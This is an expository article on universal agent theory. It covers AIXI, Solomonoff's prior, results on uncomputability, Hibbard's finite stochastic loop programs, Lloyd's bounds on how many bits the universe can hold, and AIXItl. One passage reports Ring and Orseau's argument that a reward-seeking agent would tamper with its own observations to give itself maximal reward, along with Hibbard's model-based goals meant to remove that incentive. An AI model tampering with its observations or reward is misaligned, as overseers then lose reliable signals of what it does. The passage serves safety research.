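# Finite programs in place of Turing machines and infinite sets in models of universal AI agents

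## What a universal agent is and where infinity enters its definition

A universal agent is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well across a class of environments, each given by a computer program. The definition states what acting well in an unknown world would mean for an agent with unlimited computing power, which gives theorists a standard for judging real designs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known universal agent, AIXI, in 2000 and described it at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). No computer can run AIXI, because its definition depends on infinite objects. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks these objects are unnecessary, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) he replaces them with programs of fixed finite memory and logic over finite domains. Whether that works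 depends on what purpose the infinite objects serve in the definition.

### The loop of actions and percepts

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. The agent's task is to follow a policy that maximises its total reward over its lifetime. If the environment is a series of chess games, each cycle is one move, and the reward stays at zero until the agent wins a game. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play chess badly, so the policy has to maximise the total.

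Hutter assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite lifetime. The numbers he imagines are still enormous, with about 2^16 bits for one action and percept together, a lifetime of 2^32 cycles, and 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept. Such an agent practically never meets the same situation twice, so it cannot learn by counting how often an action has led to reward in that situation before. It has to generalise from a past that does not repeat, and AIXI uses programs to do this.

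### Turing machines and the prior over programs

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. It has a finite set of internal states, a tape divided into cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the next state, the symbol to write, if any, and the direction to move the head. Hibbard's textbook example has four states and eight table entries. Everything in the machine is finite except the tape, which is infinite in the sense that its length has no bound set in advance. A computation uses only finitely many cells by any given moment, but it can always use another. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, Turing machines can carry out any computation that any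 other method can express.

A universal Turing machine reads from its tape a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and then imitates that machine step by step. The description is called a program. The definition of AIXI uses a chosen universal machine U, and each program q for U represents a possible environment. U runs q, reads the agent's actions as input, and writes percepts as output. No program may be the beginning of another, so it is always clear where the program ends and the input starts.

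The agent begins without knowing which program it faces. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything, gives a program q of |q| bits the weight 2^-|q|, which is the chance of spelling out q with |q| tosses of a fair coin. A program of 10 bits weighs 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Because no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff developed this weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter extended it to agents whose actions change what comes next. The weighting quantifies Occam's preference for simple explanations while keeping every explanation that fits the data.

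As the history h grows, programs drop out. Any program that would have produced different percepts in response to the same actions gets no further say. Write ξ(h) for the total weight of the programs that remain:

ξ(h) = the sum of 2^-|q| over all programs q that reproduce h.

The probability that percept e follows history h and action a is then ξ(hae) / ξ(h). This prediction is a mixture, an average over all surviving programs in proportion to their weights. Each program is deterministic, but the mixture also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment can be represented as a weighted collection of deterministic ones.

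AIXI's rule for acting is to maximise expected reward under this mixture. Two lines define the value V of a situation, counted back from the end of life, where V is zero:

V(h) = the largest V(ha) over all actions a

V(ha) = the sum, over all percepts e, of [ξ(hae) / ξ(h)] × [reward in e + V(hae)]

AIXI takes an action with the largest V(ha). Suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the mixture gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One action brings a total reward of 10 if the shorter program is true, and another brings 30 if the longer program is true; each brings nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 8 and 6, so AIXI takes the first action. In a real case, the sums run over infinitely many programs and over every branch of the future up to the end of life, and the agent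 must account for what it will have learned by the time it reaches each branch.

### How much the choice of machine matters

The choice of U was arbitrary, and a program that is short for one universal machine may be long for another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that anything with a program of n bits on V has a program of at most n + c bits on U. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, and c is the length of that interpreter. The same interpreter works for every program, so c does not grow with the thing described. Changing the machine therefore changes a weight in the prior by a factor of at most 2^c in one direction, and by at most a similar constant factor in the other.

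Hutter draws on this when he notes that program lengths in AIXI are defined only up to an additive constant. The constant may hardly matter for an agent with a long life ahead, but it can be decisive over a short stretch, since an interpreter of a few hundred bits can already change an environment's weight by a factor of 2 to the power of a few hundred. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Hibbard proved that for any single environment there is a universal machine for which every agent's score is, to within an arbitrarily small error, half its score in that environment. This is consistent with the theorem that shortest program lengths on different universal machines differ by at most a constant, because the constant can be large.

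### The halting problem

Some programs stop, and others run for ever. Turing proved that no program can tell the two apart in every case. Suppose a program H could take any program p and any input x and always determine correctly, in finitely many steps, whether p stops on x. We could then write a program D that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D enters an endless loop; if H answers no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if H answers that D runs for ever, and runs for ever if H answers that D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program stops on a given input, undecidable.

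This makes the prior difficult to compute, because ξ(h) depends on all the programs that reproduce h. The natural method is to run more and more programs in parallel and add 2^-|q| to a running total whenever a program q reproduces h. The total rises towards ξ(h) and never exceeds it. At any moment, though, some programs are still running, possibly short ones with a lot of weight, and no general test can determine which of them will eventually reproduce h. There is therefore no way to tell how far the total is below ξ(h).

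Strictly, that shows only that one method of calculation is unsatisfactory. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives an argument that covers every method. The version for plain sequences of bits starts by assuming that some program can compute the prior. A second program can then use it to write a sequence, choosing at every step a bit to which the prior assigns a probability of at most one half. After t steps, the prior's probability for the whole sequence is at most 2^-t, which shrinks towards zero. But the second program has a fixed length n and produces the sequence, so the prior must assign every initial stretch of it a probability of at least 2^-n. Both cannot be true when t is greater than n, so no program can compute the prior.

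They show by a similar argument that AIXI's choices are uncomputable on any universal machine. The argument uses an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and full reward forever after the first departure. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, a program could also run this environment, so the environment would have positive weight in the mixture. AIXI would receive no reward in this environment and would come to expect almost none from continuing, while the expected value of departing would always be at least the environment's weight. To maximise expected reward, AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own choices, which is a contradiction.

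### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some uncomputable things can still be approached by computation. A quantity or a choice is limit-computable if a computation can keep issuing provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one or, for a real number, come as close as one likes to the right value. One may never know when that point has come. For example, a computation can tell in the limit whether a program halts by running it and reporting "does not stop" unless it stops, then switching to "stops". The report changes at most once and ends up correct, but nobody can ever treat "does not stop" as final. Leike and Hutter treat limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ideal that no ordinary machine can approach would be useless as a guide to practice.

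The main result is that AIXI fails this test, while a version that always comes within ε of the best achievable value passes it. AIXI fails partly because of ties. The probabilities ξ(hae) / ξ(h) are limit-computable, and so are the values of the actions. But if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, so the provisional choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can ignore differences too small to matter, so its choice does settle.

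The headline result depends on how one defines value. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counted only futures in which the environment produces percepts forever, but some programs eventually stop producing them. An agent using this definition would choose a tiny reward in an environment that continues over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment. Leike and Hutter prove that under this definition neither AIXI nor the version within ε is limit-computable, at least for a universal machine of their choosing. They prefer a recursive definition, like the two lines for V above, which makes the version within ε limit-computable. For exact AIXI under the recursive definition, their upper bound is one level above the limit-computable, while their lower bound rules out only ordinary computation. They also show that, because of ties, exact optimality in one specially built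 environment is not limit-computable, but the gap between the bounds for AIXI itself remains. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) had called AIXI's actions limit-computable without qualification, but the later analysis establishes this only for the version within ε.

Nor does "within ε" bring AIXI into the range of ordinary computers. With rewards scaled so that values run from 0 to 1, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which any policy within one ninth of optimal would already solve the halting problem. (Computable variants do exist, such as Hutter's AIXItl, which caps the length and running time of programs.)

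### Arithmetic and proofs

AIXI contains no theorem prover. In Hutter's account, the agent might learn logical deduction because it increases its reward, but deduction is not built into the architecture. Other theoretical agents do act on proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for instance, rewrites its own program only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase expected reward. A different body of theory matters for such agents, and infinity enters that theory in a different way.

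The usual setting is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms state that adding 1 never gives 0 and that adding 1 to different numbers gives different results. They also define addition and multiplication step by step. Finally, they include induction, which means that if something holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. A claim about every number covers infinitely many cases, so it needs a proof rather than a case-by-case check. Since texts can be encoded as numbers, statements about numbers can also be statements about programs, or about proofs from these same axioms.

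Kurt Gödel used this encoding to prove his incompleteness theorems. The first is that a consistent theory of this kind, meaning one that never proves both a statement and its negation, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The halting problem helps explain why. If the axioms led only to truths and settled every question of the form "does p stop on x?", a program could decide halting by listing proofs until it found the answer, which no program can do. The second theorem applies to any theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, given some technical conditions on how the theory expresses provability. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

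Löb's theorem says that, for any statement S, the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when they already prove S, even though anyone who trusts the axioms would seem bound to accept the claim. The second incompleteness theorem follows if S is "0 = 1". The claim then amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, so the theory can prove the claim only if it can also prove 0 = 1, in which case it is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove the claim for every S, which is a difficulty for an agent that wants to prove it can trust a successor with the same axioms.

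### Four places where infinity enters

Infinity has entered definitions of universal agents through the tape, the set of programs, the time horizon and the numbers that the logic covers. These choices are separate, so a definition can be finite in one respect and infinite in the others. AIXI's actions and percepts, for example, were finite from the start.

Setting a memory limit for every program before it runs removes the need for an infinite tape. But if the limits vary from program to program with no maximum, the agent still has to spread its prior over an infinite list of programs, as it does with Hibbard's own class.

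Cutting the list down to finitely many programs does not help much if the tape stays unlimited. Even a single environment program could read the agent's actions as the text of another program, run that program, and give a reward if it ever stops. To know whether a given string of actions will ever earn a reward, the agent would have to solve the halting problem.

An infinite time horizon causes a separate problem, even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Hutter imagines a worker who earns l days of holiday with every √l consecutive days of work, and for whom only holidays count as reward. With 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. With an endless life, another day of work always earns a longer holiday later, so the worker never stops working and never gets any reward. Discounting, which counts later rewards for less, can avoid this, though it usually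 introduces an arbitrary time scale. A finite lifetime also solves the worker's problem, but it leaves the prior unchanged. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) treat the finite lifetime separately and find that AIXI is still uncomputable, again for a universal machine of their choosing. Their result concerns the general rule that takes a lifetime and returns the best policy for it. For any one lifetime, the best policy is a finite table that some program contains, but knowing that such a program exists doesn't help to find it.

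An agent can reason about the infinite set of natural numbers whether or not its memory, its lifetime or the set of programs it considers is infinite. The Peano axioms fit on a page, so an agent with a small fixed memory and a lifetime of a hundred cycles can still reason from them, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems then limit what it can prove about its own reasoning. AIXI, by contrast, proves nothing about numbers but is still uncomputable because of the programs in its prior.

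## The case for finite definitions

If the universe can hold only a limited number of bits, a program with limited memory can describe any environment an agent will meet in it. A definition of such an agent could therefore leave out the infinite tape without excluding any real environment. In his 2014 conference paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard argues on these grounds that infinite tapes and Peano arithmetic add "unnecessary theoretical complexity" to the theory of AI. He works out the finite replacement in detail in Chapter 4 of his book.

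### How many bits the universe can hold

The number comes from Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, which treats the universe as a physical system like any other and counts its possible states. A system with eight distinguishable quantum states can register three bits, because 2^3 = 8. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. Lloyd starts with matter and energy alone. Matter would have the most possible states if all of it turned into radiation, and the standard formulas for radiation then give about 10^90 bits for the observable universe.

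Gravity may add many more bits. Two ideas from black hole physics, the Bekenstein bound and the holographic principle, imply that the information in a region cannot exceed its surface area divided by the square of the Planck length, a tiny unit derived from the constants of quantum theory and gravity. For the observable universe, this limit is about 10^120 bits. Lloyd warns that an accurate count must wait for a full quantum theory of gravity, and in Edge's *The Computational Universe* he calls the theories behind the larger figure "somewhat speculative".

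Hibbard uses the larger figure, 10^120, and describes the physics behind a finite limit as well confirmed, though that description fits 10^90 better. The larger figure is still the safer choice, because a higher limit admits more environments. His argument requires only that some finite limit exists, so it would lose its premise if gravity turned out to store information without bound.

The limit rises with time, because Lloyd's formula for the number of bits, with gravity included, is the square of the age of the universe in units of the Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds). Hibbard wants a limit that will hold for a trillion years, which is about 73 times the present age of 13.7 billion years. The square of 73 is about 5,300, so 10^120 bits become about 5 × 10^123, which he rounds up to 10^124, leaving little margin. *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, by the AI researcher Stephen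 Omohundro (2014), draws on Lloyd's work for a figure of 10^122 operations since the big bang, and in Lloyd's formulas the number of operations equals the number of bits with gravity included. Starting from 10^122, the limit for a trillion years would be about 5 × 10^125. The higher figure doesn't harm the argument, since Hibbard says that a much larger limit would serve equally well as long as it is finite.

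Lloyd counts quantum bits, and an ordinary computer may need vastly more memory than a quantum computer to simulate the same system. A conventional program that simulated the whole universe might therefore need far more than 10^124 bits, but the number would still be finite for a fixed precision and a fixed stretch of time.

### Why he thinks the choice is an ethical one

Physics shows at most that a theory of agents can do without infinity. Hibbard argues that it should, because designing AI systems to help people rather than harm them is hard enough already. If infinite sets add difficulties that have no counterpart in the world, working on those difficulties takes researchers' effort away from the real problems. Hibbard concludes that the ethical choice is to keep infinite sets out of the theory of ethical AI.

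This argument works only if the finite theory can still express the real problems. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives evidence that it can, at least for one central safety problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that a reward-seeking agent would choose to tamper with its own observations if it could, because it could then give itself the highest reward all the time. Hibbard points out that their argument uses the equations for the value of an action and doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities. The danger is therefore the same for an agent that considers only finite programs, and researchers can study it without Turing machines.

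### Programs with a fixed memory

Hibbard replaces programs for a universal Turing machine with finite stochastic loop programs, which are ordinary computer programs with a few restrictions. Every array (a block of memory that holds a list of values) must have a size written into the program. No function may call itself, because a chain of unfinished calls could take up unlimited memory. The number of times a loop repeats must be set before the loop begins. This rules out "while" loops, which repeat as long as some condition holds and so may never end. The programs are called stochastic because they have access to a source of truly random numbers.

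The rules on arrays and functions make it possible to calculate a program's total memory before it runs. The rule on loops ensures that the program always produces its next observation after a limited number of steps. In 2011 Hibbard had asked only for fixed arrays, random numbers and no recursion, but such a program can still loop forever without exceeding its memory. He added the rule on loops in the book to prevent this.

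The random numbers let a single program describe a noisy environment. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin in each cycle and shows the agent the result. There are 2^100 possible sequences of 100 tosses, and a deterministic program can produce only one of them, so AIXI has to represent the coin as a weighted collection of programs that covers them all. A stochastic program needs only one instruction, which returns a random bit. Hibbard argues that the single stochastic program is the simpler model of a universe like ours, where physics is uncertain.

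Every finite stochastic loop program is equivalent to a Markov decision process, a standard model in the study of decision-making. Such a process has a finite set of states and a table. For each state and each action, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and observation. To turn a program into a process, one treats each possible content of the program's memory as a state. The program may carry out thousands of instructions between receiving an action and producing an observation, but the process covers all of them in one transition. The memory isn't reset between cycles, so the state carries over whatever the program has stored. (Strictly, the process is a partially observable one, because the agent sees only the observations and has to infer the state.)

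A program with n bits of memory can have 2^n possible memory contents, so the equivalent process can have up to 2^n states. With 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, that is about 2 × 10^90 states. A table with one row per state would need more bits than all the matter in the observable universe can hold, by Lloyd's count.

Hibbard prefers programs to tables partly because they are smaller and partly because they help an agent generalize. Suppose an environment has 20 lamps and 20 switches, and each switch turns its own lamp on or off. A program can describe this with an array of 20 bits and an instruction that flips the bit for whichever switch the agent presses. A table needs a row for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of lamps with each of the 20 switches, or nearly 21 million rows. An agent that looks for short programs can conclude after a few presses that all the switches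 work the same way, whereas an agent that fills in a table row by row learns nothing about combinations it has not yet seen. Hibbard compares this to the discovery of scientific laws, because a short program must express what many observations have in common as a single rule, which then applies to new observations too. AIXI's programs have the same advantage, and the restrictions on memory and loops do not remove it.

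### From a history to an action

The agent starts with a prior over all finite stochastic loop programs, written in a language in which no program is the beginning of another. A program q of |q| bits gets the weight

φ(q) = 2^-|q|,

just as in AIXI. In an earlier version, Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, used 4^-|q| because his language allowed one program to be the beginning of another. There are up to 2^n programs of n bits in such a language. With weights of 2^-n, the programs of each length could add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. With weights of 4^-n, they add up to at most 2^-n, and the total stays within 1.

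The difference from AIXI lies in what the agent does with the prior. Write P(h | q) for the probability that program q produces the observations in the history h when it receives the actions in h. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of q given the history is P(h | q) × φ(q), divided by the overall probability of h. That divisor is the same for every program, so it makes no difference to which program comes out on top. The agent picks the most likely model:

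λ(h) = the program q with the largest P(h | q) × φ(q).

It then makes all its predictions with this one program. The probability of any longer history h′ that begins with h is

ρ(h′) = P(h′ | λ(h)).

From this, the agent obtains the probability ρ(o | ha) of each observation o after history h and action a, and it chooses its action with two equations much like AIXI's:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × the largest v(ha) over all actions a

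v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Here u is a utility function that gives each history a number from 0 to 1. It replaces the reward that AIXI receives from the environment. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent takes an action with the largest v(ha). Hibbard's 2014 paper also sets a last time step T, after which all values are zero. The calculation is then a tree with finitely many branches, like an analysis of a chess game up to a fixed number of moves.

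An agent that relies on a single program can choose an action with a lower expected reward. Suppose that after some history one program has a probability of 0.8 and another has 0.2. One action brings a total reward of 10 if the more likely program is true, another brings 50 if the less likely one is true, and each brings nothing otherwise. An agent that averages over both programs expects 8 from the first action and 10 from the second, so it takes the second. Hibbard's agent treats the more likely program as certain and takes the first. For the same reason, it ignores the benefit of finding out which program is true, which AIXI includes in its plans. Hibbard handles exploration separately, with a training period in which a different utility function rewards the agent for learning about its environment.

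Hibbard claims, without proof, that in finite environments agents of this kind are as optimal as those that use AIXI's mixture. The two-program example shows that the claim cannot hold for every history, since the two agents can choose differently while the evidence is still mixed. It could hold only in the long run, once one program has become far more likely than the others. In his book, Hibbard examines when this happens and finds that the most likely program is not always the true one.

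### A worked example

Hibbard illustrates the choice of model with an agent that has two actions, a and b, and observes 0 or 1 in each cycle. After three cycles, the history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), where each action is followed by the observation from that cycle.

The simplest candidate has no memory and ignores the agent's actions. It produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces this history with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

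Another candidate has two internal states, s0 and s1, and starts in s0. Its behaviour depends on its state and on the agent's action:

| What the program does next | In s0, after a | In s0, after b | In s1, after a | In s1, after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 0, goes to s0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Produces 1, goes to s0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Produces 0, goes to s1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Produces 1, goes to s1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

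The agent cannot see the states, so the calculation has to add the probabilities of every path through them that fits the history. In the first cycle, the program can produce a 1 and stay in s0, with a probability of 0.3, or produce a 1 and move to s1, with a probability of 0.5. In the second cycle, it must produce a 0 in response to *a*. From s0, it does so and stays in s0 with a probability of 0.2. From s1, it does so and returns to s0 with a probability of 1.0. Both paths are in s0 when the third cycle starts, and the only way to produce a 1 in response to *b* from there is to move to s1, with a probability of 0.4. One path has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 and the other has 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the program produces the history with a probability of 0.024 + 0.2 = 0.224.

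This is 1.75 times the probability under the memoryless program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a factor of 1.75 offsets log2(1.75) extra bits, or about 0.81. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the agent would choose the two-state program only if it were no longer than the memoryless one. That is very unlikely, because the two-state program has to encode sixteen table entries and the memoryless program only two probabilities. After three cycles, the agent would almost certainly choose the memoryless program of the two.

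One more cycle can change this ratio a great deal. Both paths end in s1, where the two-state program always responds to action a with a 0. Suppose the agent does a. If it sees a 1, the two-state program's probability falls to zero, which rules it out. If it sees a 0, the two-state program's probability stays at 0.224, while the memoryless program's falls to 0.128 × 0.2 = 0.0256. The ratio is then 8.75, enough to offset three extra bits of program length. At the average rate of the first three cycles, about 0.27 bits per cycle, a program 100 bits longer would need about 370 cycles to overtake a simpler one.

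The program's internal states can help define the agent's goals as well as predict observations. Hibbard wants to define goals in terms of the agent's model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by faking its observations. If the model is a single program, a goal can refer to that program's states. In the example, the path through s1 accounts for 0.2 of the total of 0.224, so after three cycles the agent can be 89 per cent sure that the environment was in s1 after the first cycle. If the designers value s1 at 1 and the alternative at 0, the utility is 0.89, even though no observation showed the state directly. In a mixture, each program has its own variables, so the goal would have to be matched to each program separately. Even with one program, the designers do not know in advance which variables the agent will learn, so they have to describe what they care about and rely on the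 agent to find it in the program. Hibbard accepts that this search may fail.

### Why the most likely model is computable

Hibbard's Proposition 4.1 shows that, for any finite history, the agent can finish its search for the most likely program even though the class of finite stochastic loop programs is infinite.

The proof uses a lookup table, a program that contains the observations in h and prints them in order, whatever the agent does. If the table is n bits long, its score, P(h | q) × φ(q), is 1 × 2^-n, because it produces the history with certainty. Any program longer than n bits has a prior weight of at most half of 2^-n, and P(h | q) cannot exceed 1, so it scores lower. The most likely model therefore has at most n bits. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of at most n bits, so the agent can go through them all and keep the program with the highest score.

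The agent must also be able to compute P(h | q) for each program on the list, and the restrictions on the programs ensure that it can. All loops end, and a program with limited memory can use random numbers of only limited precision, so the program can run through the history in only finitely many ways. The agent can follow each run and add up the probabilities of the runs that match the history, as in the example with two states.

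The cap on length would also apply to Turing machines, since they can run lookup tables too. But because of the halting problem, an agent using Turing machines would not be guaranteed to finish checking every program on the list. The proposition therefore depends on both parts of Hibbard's proposal. Choosing a single best program makes the list finite, and restricting loops and memory makes it possible to check each program on it.

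An agent with finite programs could also keep AIXI's mixture and use all the programs at once:

ρ(h) = the sum of P(h | q) × φ(q) over all programs q.

This would respect the principle, which Hibbard attributes to Epicurus, of keeping every explanation that fits the observations. The sum has infinitely many terms, so the agent cannot complete it, but Hibbard notes that it can approximate the result to any desired precision in finite time. With his earlier prior of 4^-|q|, programs longer than L bits have a total weight of at most 2^-L, so an agent that stops at length L knows that its error is no larger than that. The same method works with the prior of 2^-|q| if the language allows a bound on the total weight of the long programs. AIXI's mixture is much harder to approximate in this way, because the agent cannot tell from the running total how much is still missing. Most of the gain in computability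 thus comes from restricting the programs, and an agent could have it without giving up the mixture.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard also uses a model that the agent can compute exactly, as part of a proposal to build a powerful agent in two stages. The first agent observes people and physical objects for a period set by its designers, then computes and reports the most likely model of that history. It does not act during this period. Many separate agents of human-level ability act in its place, for example by talking to people, and it observes these exchanges too. Because the history is complete before the computation starts, the report cannot change the data used to score it. Hibbard concludes that this agent has no reason to do anything except report the best model. A second agent would then act in the world, guided by the model's information about human values.

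### What the computation would cost

The search is finite, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the history. If each observation is a single bit, the lookup table for 500 cycles needs about 500 bits, so there are 2^500 or more candidate strings. Omohundro converts the 10^122 operations available to the visible universe since the big bang to roughly 2^406. Even at one operation per string, that would be too few by a factor of about 2 × 10^28. With richer observations, the agent would not finish its first cycle. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, at one byte per pixel, has more than 56,000 bits.

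Planning also takes a lot of computation. With ten actions and ten possible observations, each further cycle multiplies the number of branches by 100, so a plan for 20 cycles has 10^40 branches. Hibbard (2015) says in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that these equations can demand "impossibly great computing resources". In his book, he also calls the search for a model impractical as a way of learning about an environment. The proposition does not exclude faster methods than trying every program, but he does not offer one that is sure to find the most likely model.

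The physical limits that make the infinite tape unnecessary also make Hibbard's own agent impossible to build in practice. He claims only that a finitely computable theoretical framework is useful. For very short histories, a researcher could find the most likely model exactly and use it to check a faster method, which is impossible with AIXI. Hibbard thinks that inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than the paradoxes of infinite sets. He responds with the self-modelling agent, which learns to predict the value of its actions from its own past returns and so avoids searching the tree of possible futures.

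## The case for keeping the Turing machine as the ideal

Hutter knows that nobody can run AIXI. He defends it because its definition is short and covers every environment that a program can produce, and because limits on time and memory can be added later, when someone builds an approximation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the current version of this position. Hutter and Legg are among its authors.

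### One definition for every computable environment

AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment. Genewein and colleagues also assume that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process using finite resources. If that is right, the prior covers every environment that could physically exist, including those with people in them. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption widely accepted but not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose's suggestion that consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate. Standard theories of learning agents make much stronger assumptions, for instance that the environment's rules never change.

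No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the prior weights the environments in this class, though a specialised agent may do better in any one of them. Genewein and colleagues use this optimum as an upper bound on machine intelligence, which real systems can approach from below as they get more computing power. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a direct guide to building a modern engine.

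Hutter defines the ideal without limits on computing so that the problem can be specified before anyone asks how to compute a solution. He points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because the rules of chess already specify what to compute, while nobody has specified the problem of driving well in an unknown world. He proposes AIXI as such a specification. Once we have it, he argues, the rest of the AI problem is computational, though still very hard.

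The definition also separates how much data an agent needs from how much computing it needs. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that anyone can break by factoring a certain large number. A program that factors the number and then decrypts the message is short but extremely slow. AIXI ignores running time, so it needs very little data to learn to decrypt. The problem is therefore easy in terms of data but hard in terms of computing, a distinction that would be lost in a theory that counted the two together.

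A recent result supports the claim of generality. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias between 0.1 and 0.9. A Bayesian statistician gives a series of tosses its average probability over all these biases, known as the evidence. The biases form a continuum, whereas AIXI's prior is a sum over separate programs, so it isn't obvious that the prior covers this case. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows that the version of the prior for plain sequences does cover it. For any computable statistical model that meets some smoothness conditions, the paper constructs a single program whose probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence, however long the data. In the coin example, the program would choose a range of biases at random, keep narrowing it, and draw each toss using the middle of the current range. Because the prior's sum includes this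 program, the prior always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the evidence.

This favours Turing machines over Hibbard's finite programs less than it may seem, because the memory that Troiani and Murfet's program needs grows slowly as it narrows the range. The program needs about 2 log2(n) bits per parameter to record the range after n data points. For 10^120 data points, one for every bit that the observable universe can hold by Lloyd's larger figure, that is about 797 bits per parameter. A program with fixed memory could therefore do nearly the same for any amount of data that our universe could supply.

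The argument from physics has the same weakness, because finite programs with enough memory can also describe any environment in a finite universe. Genewein and colleagues object that restricting the class of environments requires strong assumptions, even if they are only implicit. Hibbard's restriction seems mild by that standard, since he assumes only that some finite limit exists and sets no maximum across programs. The better argument for the Turing machine is simplicity. AIXI's definition refers to all programs for a universal machine, so it needs no rules about arrays or loops and no estimate of what the universe can hold.

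### AIXItl, a version with limits

If limits belong in the approximations, someone has to show how to add them. Hutter's attempt is AIXItl, which limits computing time per cycle to t and program length to l.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, searches through policies. The candidate programs are complete agents, which may use any shortcut and may store information from earlier cycles. Hutter also works out a more obvious method, which restricts the prior to environment programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps. He rejects it because, in chess, the resulting agent would be guaranteed to outplay only opponents that search every line of play by brute force within time t, and such opponents play badly.

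In every cycle, each competing program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward to expect if it chooses the actions from now on. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate, so a terrible program could win by outputting a huge one. To prevent this, Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that, for every possible history, its estimate is no higher than the program's true value under AIXI's full mixture.

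This can be proved even though nobody can compute the true value, because the value can be approached from below. A program can run many environment programs for a fixed number of steps, add up the weighted rewards found so far, and output the total as its claim. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so whatever the search has missed could only raise the total. The way the program works therefore guarantees that its claim is never too high, though it may be too low. With more steps, such claims can come as close as one likes to the best achievable value.

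AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it writes out every string of a chosen length P and checks whether the string proves that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history for up to t steps each. If a program has not answered by then, AIXItl sets its claim to zero.
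4. It finds the program with the highest claim and takes the action which that program suggests.
5. It receives the next percept and goes back to step 3.

AIXItl can select a different program in each cycle. Hutter proved that its claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits l and t that has a proof of length at most P.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, because there are about 2^l programs to run. For l = 100 bits, 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. If t is a billion steps, roughly what a simple processor does in a second, one cycle takes about 1.3 × 10^39 steps. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 trillion years, or 2,900 times the age of the universe. And 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text, too short for any interesting agent. Each further bit doubles the number of steps. Omohundro's figure of 10^122 operations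 since the big bang would be enough for one cycle with l at about 375 bits, or 47 characters.

The proof search in step 1 takes even more computation, although AIXItl does it only once. It takes on the order of P^2 × 2^P steps, and Hutter expects P to be much larger than l, since a proof about a program has to contain a description of the program as well as the reasoning about it. If P is 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10^307 steps.

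Hutter lists several gaps in the theorem besides the amount of computation required. AIXItl is only guaranteed to match programs that output high, justified estimates of their own reward, so it may pass over a program that acts well but can't estimate how well. A program that never overestimates its reward may also be excluded because no proof of this exists, or only a very long one. Finally, the selected program may have to continue a plan that another program began, like a player taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

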